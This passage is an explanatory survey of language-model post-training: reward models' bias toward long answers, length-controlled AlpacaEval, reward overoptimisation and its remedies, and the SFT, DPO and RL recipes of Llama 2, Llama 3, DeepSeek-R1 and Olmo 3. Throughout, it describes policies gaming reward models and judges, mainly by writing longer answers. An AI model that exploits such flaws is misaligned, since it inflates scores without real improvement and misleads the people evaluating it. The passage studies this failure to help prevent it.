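The best-documented error in reward models is scoring long answers too highly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied PPO-style training in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, training still reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. They attribute the problem mainly to reward models, which easily learn a length bias from the preference data.

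That finding could mean that training taught the models little except to write more, or that the evaluation also rewarded length. Language-model judges do reward length. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported these figures in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which introduced the correction behind the AlpacaEval 2 scores quoted in earlier sections. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

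P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality + length + instruction))

The first term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the last accounts for how difficult each instruction is for the baseline. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(z), where z is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, doubling a large difference adds little. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

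Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient is 1. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the two prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' developers had exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

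*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both short and long answers from each model. If a model always writes long answers, the regression has to extrapolate how its short ones would have fared. The correction also adjusts only for length, and judges have other biases, such as favouring lists.

Removing all influence of length from a reward model isn't clearly right either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer fuller answers and sometimes ask for them. Corrections can also have the opposite of their intended effect on new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction meant to reduce length bias raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model on an unfamiliar benchmark.

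Penalising length does not prevent overoptimisation either. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. Small models relied more on length than large ones, perhaps because length is an easy pattern to learn.

### Remedies

**Larger reward models** help under strong optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that b fell steadily as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher. This fits the earlier result that Ivison and colleagues could weaken the KL penalty with a 70-billion-parameter reward model without the sharp drop in average performance they saw with a 13-billion-parameter one.

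**More preference data** also helps, but slowly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. In their simplified model, true scores are normally distributed, and the largest possible gain grows roughly as

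√(smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. Raising K above about ln M brings no further gain in this model and risks overoptimisation. A developer with more data can therefore allow more divergence, but only in proportion to the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles ln M and raises the ceiling by just 41%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score with best-of-n closely followed √(ln M), and it clearly did not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, however, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. They did not train a policy or use human judges, so it is still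 unknown whether the rule holds for PPO.

A stronger KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with and without a penalty had the same gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

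*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues for both limiting how far the policy moves and changing the reward itself. A changed reward can still fail under heavy optimisation, and optimising less doesn't fix an unreliable one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists several changes to the reward, including lowering scores where the reward model is uncertain, combining several reward models, and separating length from quality.

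**Early stopping** needs a measure of quality that wasn't used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fresh human judgements along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Since the three-epoch run peaked at different times on different benchmarks, the developer also has to decide which abilities matter most.

**Fresh labels** address the cause more directly. PPO already trains on new answers, but a reward model trained only once may have had nothing similar in its training data. The developer can pause the run, have people compare the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the gain.

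With the invented PPO values from the table, one run to d = 10 gains 1.40, while four rounds of d = 2.5 gain 1.04 each, or 4.17 in total. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because a policy that has already improved has less left to gain. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Even with fresh labels, the random errors in the first example of this section waste part of the optimisation in every round.

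## How do developers combine the three methods?

Developers usually run these methods one after another. They typically fine-tune the model on examples produced by rejection sampling, then apply DPO, and then use reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks that a program can check. Since 2023, developers have shifted their emphasis from rejection sampling towards reinforcement learning.

### Llama 2: PPO after rejection sampling

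Meta trained five versions of its Llama 2 chat model on human preferences. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Meta kept retraining its reward models on answers from the latest chat models, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

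According to the paper, the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, while PPO generates one but updates the policy between batches. Repeating rejection sampling over several rounds makes this difference "less pronounced", which is consistent with the earlier calculation, where each round samples from an improved model.

Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on those answers, so they could learn from answers they would rarely have written themselves.

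Repeated imitation also made the model lose some skills. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which fixed the problem.

The PPO stage was short, with 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each. For the largest model, each iteration took about 330 seconds, so the whole stage took 18 to 37 hours. PPO started from a model that rejection sampling had already improved, so the recipe doesn't show how well PPO would have done from the first round.

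### Llama 3: DPO instead of PPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with five steps:

1. Annotators compare answers from two different models, and sometimes edit the better one.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best model from the previous round writes 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks one.
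4. Meta fine-tunes a model on these answers, along with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. DPO trains the resulting model, mainly on the newest comparisons.

The last step uses recent comparisons because their answers are closer to what the current policy would write. The recipe is therefore a slow form of semi-online DPO, with new answers generated once per round instead of every few training steps. Meta also added the imitation loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep the probability of those answers from falling.

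Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Meta adds that reinforcement-learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". The compute claim is plausible for a model with 405 billion parameters, but the quality claim is harder to assess because the paper's section on DPO gives no scores or settings for PPO. In tests by Xu and colleagues, tuning alone moved PPO from far below iterative DPO to well above it on code.

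Rejection sampling needs information from outside the model. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on the model's own code, performance did not improve and sometimes got worse. Meta therefore ran the generated programs, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only conversations whose final code passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

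Selection could also be too strict. When Meta kept only code that a model judge rated perfect for correctness and style, benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Meta solved this by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

### DeepSeek-R1: rejection sampling after reinforcement learning

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first applied GRPO to a pretrained model without any SFT. They used rule-based rewards, which came from checking mathematical answers and running code. Training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

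To train R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of readable reasoning examples.
2. GRPO, mainly with rule-based rewards.
3. Rejection sampling from the model produced by the second stage, followed by SFT on the selected answers and other data.
4. GRPO with both rule-based rewards and learned reward models.

The table shows scores after each stage. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

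| Benchmark | R1-Zero | 1. SFT | 2. GRPO | 3. Rejection sampling and SFT | 4. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to pass on what the previous model had learned through reinforcement learning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says that DeepSeek kept only correct answers for the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek also added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) says made the training set more diverse. The new model scored 4.1 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model that wrote the reasoning examples, but that is only about one problem out of 30. The 19-point gain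 on Aider-Polyglot is more substantial, and DeepSeek attributes it to the added data, which included software engineering.

The final stage mostly improved general answers. It ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer use could lead the policy to exploit them. Even so, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 25.5 points. The Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but it is probably inflated because DeepSeek had used that benchmark's prompt format to label the 66,000 pairs that trained the helpfulness reward model.

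DeepSeek's settings constrained the policy much less than standard PPO does. In the first GRPO stage, ε was 10, which raised the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from the usual 1.2 to 11. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and the current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps.

### Olmo 3: a measured gain from each stage

The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models, so we can follow each stage more closely. The order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning came from earlier models, including those in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they trained Olmo 3 Think, which reasons in writing before it answers:

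1. **SFT** used about 2.3 million examples. Some came from rejection sampling with other models. For one set of coding problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt, and the developers kept those that passed tests.
2. **DPO** used up to 200,000 pairs without human labels. The preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the other from Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the much larger model usually answers better.
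3. **Reinforcement learning** used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts. Verifiers scored mathematics, code and precise instructions. A language model judged general chat, which made up about 20% of the prompts.

The developers first ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model for 750 steps and later continued to 2,300. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions that differ from those used in training.

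| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO contributed most of the improvement in code, while reinforcement learning greatly improved instruction following. On AlpacaEval 2, the longer reinforcement learning run erased the entire gain from DPO, even though some of the run's rewards came from a chat judge. The 7-billion-parameter version's score instead rose from 50.6 after DPO to 52.1 after reinforcement learning.

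The extra steps took about 113,000 GPU-hours, compared with at most about 1,150 for a DPO run. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, and they report that performance was still improving when they stopped.

How much a stage adds also depends on what the model has already learned. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 34.6 points to its score, but only 7.4 to that of the Think model, which had already learned to reason at length during SFT.

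### Does the model need both DPO and reinforcement learning?

Ettinger and colleagues tested this by leaving out stages on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Each average covers ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

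DPO alone added 2.6 points over SFT, and reinforcement learning alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, almost the sum of the two, so their gains overlapped little. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best after DPO. That combination scored highest, but reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than after SFT alone (1.8). Each row comes from a single run, so small differences are uncertain.

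DPO also improved a development model that further SFT made worse. The model's average score rose from 70.3 to 72.9 with DPO on preference pairs, but fell to 64.5 with continued SFT on the preferred answers from those pairs. The preferred answers were no longer good enough to copy, but the model could still learn from the contrast between them and much worse answers. All the answers came from other models, so a DPO stage can be useful without fresh samples from the model being trained, although such samples might have improved the result further.

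In tests for the Instruct model, scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME 2024 scores kept rising with more. The developers therefore tuned the dataset's size as they would a learning rate.

The model that scored best after DPO did not always score best after further training. For the Instruct model, the developers removed chat pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. After DPO on the remaining pairs, the model wrote shorter answers and did worse on mathematics, but it improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and scored higher in the end. The developers suspect that shorter reasoning made better use of the 8,000-token limit on each training answer.

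### Practice in 2026: more reinforcement learning and specialist teachers

Reinforcement learning now uses more GPU-hours than pretraining for some models. Lambert estimates that it used about four times as many for Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model from November 2026. The estimate is rough because the model's developer, Thinking Machines, did not report how many GPUs it used for pretraining.

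The largest companies appear to have made the same shift. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% to 55%, while the share used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

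Longer tasks explain part of the increase. In one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and a single turn for mathematics and science. Many tasks also need another language model to grade the result.

Some developers also use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They start with a shared SFT model and train a separate copy for each area, such as mathematics or code, using SFT and reinforcement learning. These specialists then teach a single student model. Lambert traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among later models trained with it.

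In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives a probability for each token in it. The training signal for a token is

ln(π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) / π_student(yₜ | sₜ))

If the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the signal is ln(40/10), or +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the signal is −2.30. This signal is PPO's KL penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model. The student learns from its own answers, as in PPO, but gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

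Training specialist models separately can avoid conflicts between tasks. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes a recommendation model that can reason before suggesting an item. Reasoning made the model's results worse after reinforcement learning on several areas at once, but improved them after training on a single area. The developers therefore trained specialists first and then combined them using rejection-sampling fine-tuning or distillation.

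In Olmo 3, by contrast, reinforcement learning on instruction following alone lowered the model's AlpacaEval score, while training on a mixture of tasks kept the score high. The two projects differ too much in their models and tasks to show when training specialist models is worth the extra work.

### The alternatives that developers rejected

A successful recipe shows that its stages can work together, but not that another combination would have done worse. Meta chose DPO in 2024 and DeepSeek chose GRPO six months later, but the difference may reflect the source of the rewards more than the algorithms, because DeepSeek relied mainly on verifiers and limited its use of learned preference rewards.

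Even the Olmo 3 test does not compare the algorithms on equal terms. The DPO and reinforcement learning stages used different data and very different amounts of compute, and no run replaced either stage with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own answers.

Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement-learning experiments were too slow and expensive for them to test every dataset and algorithm. They developed the data mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter model because they lacked the time and compute to design another.
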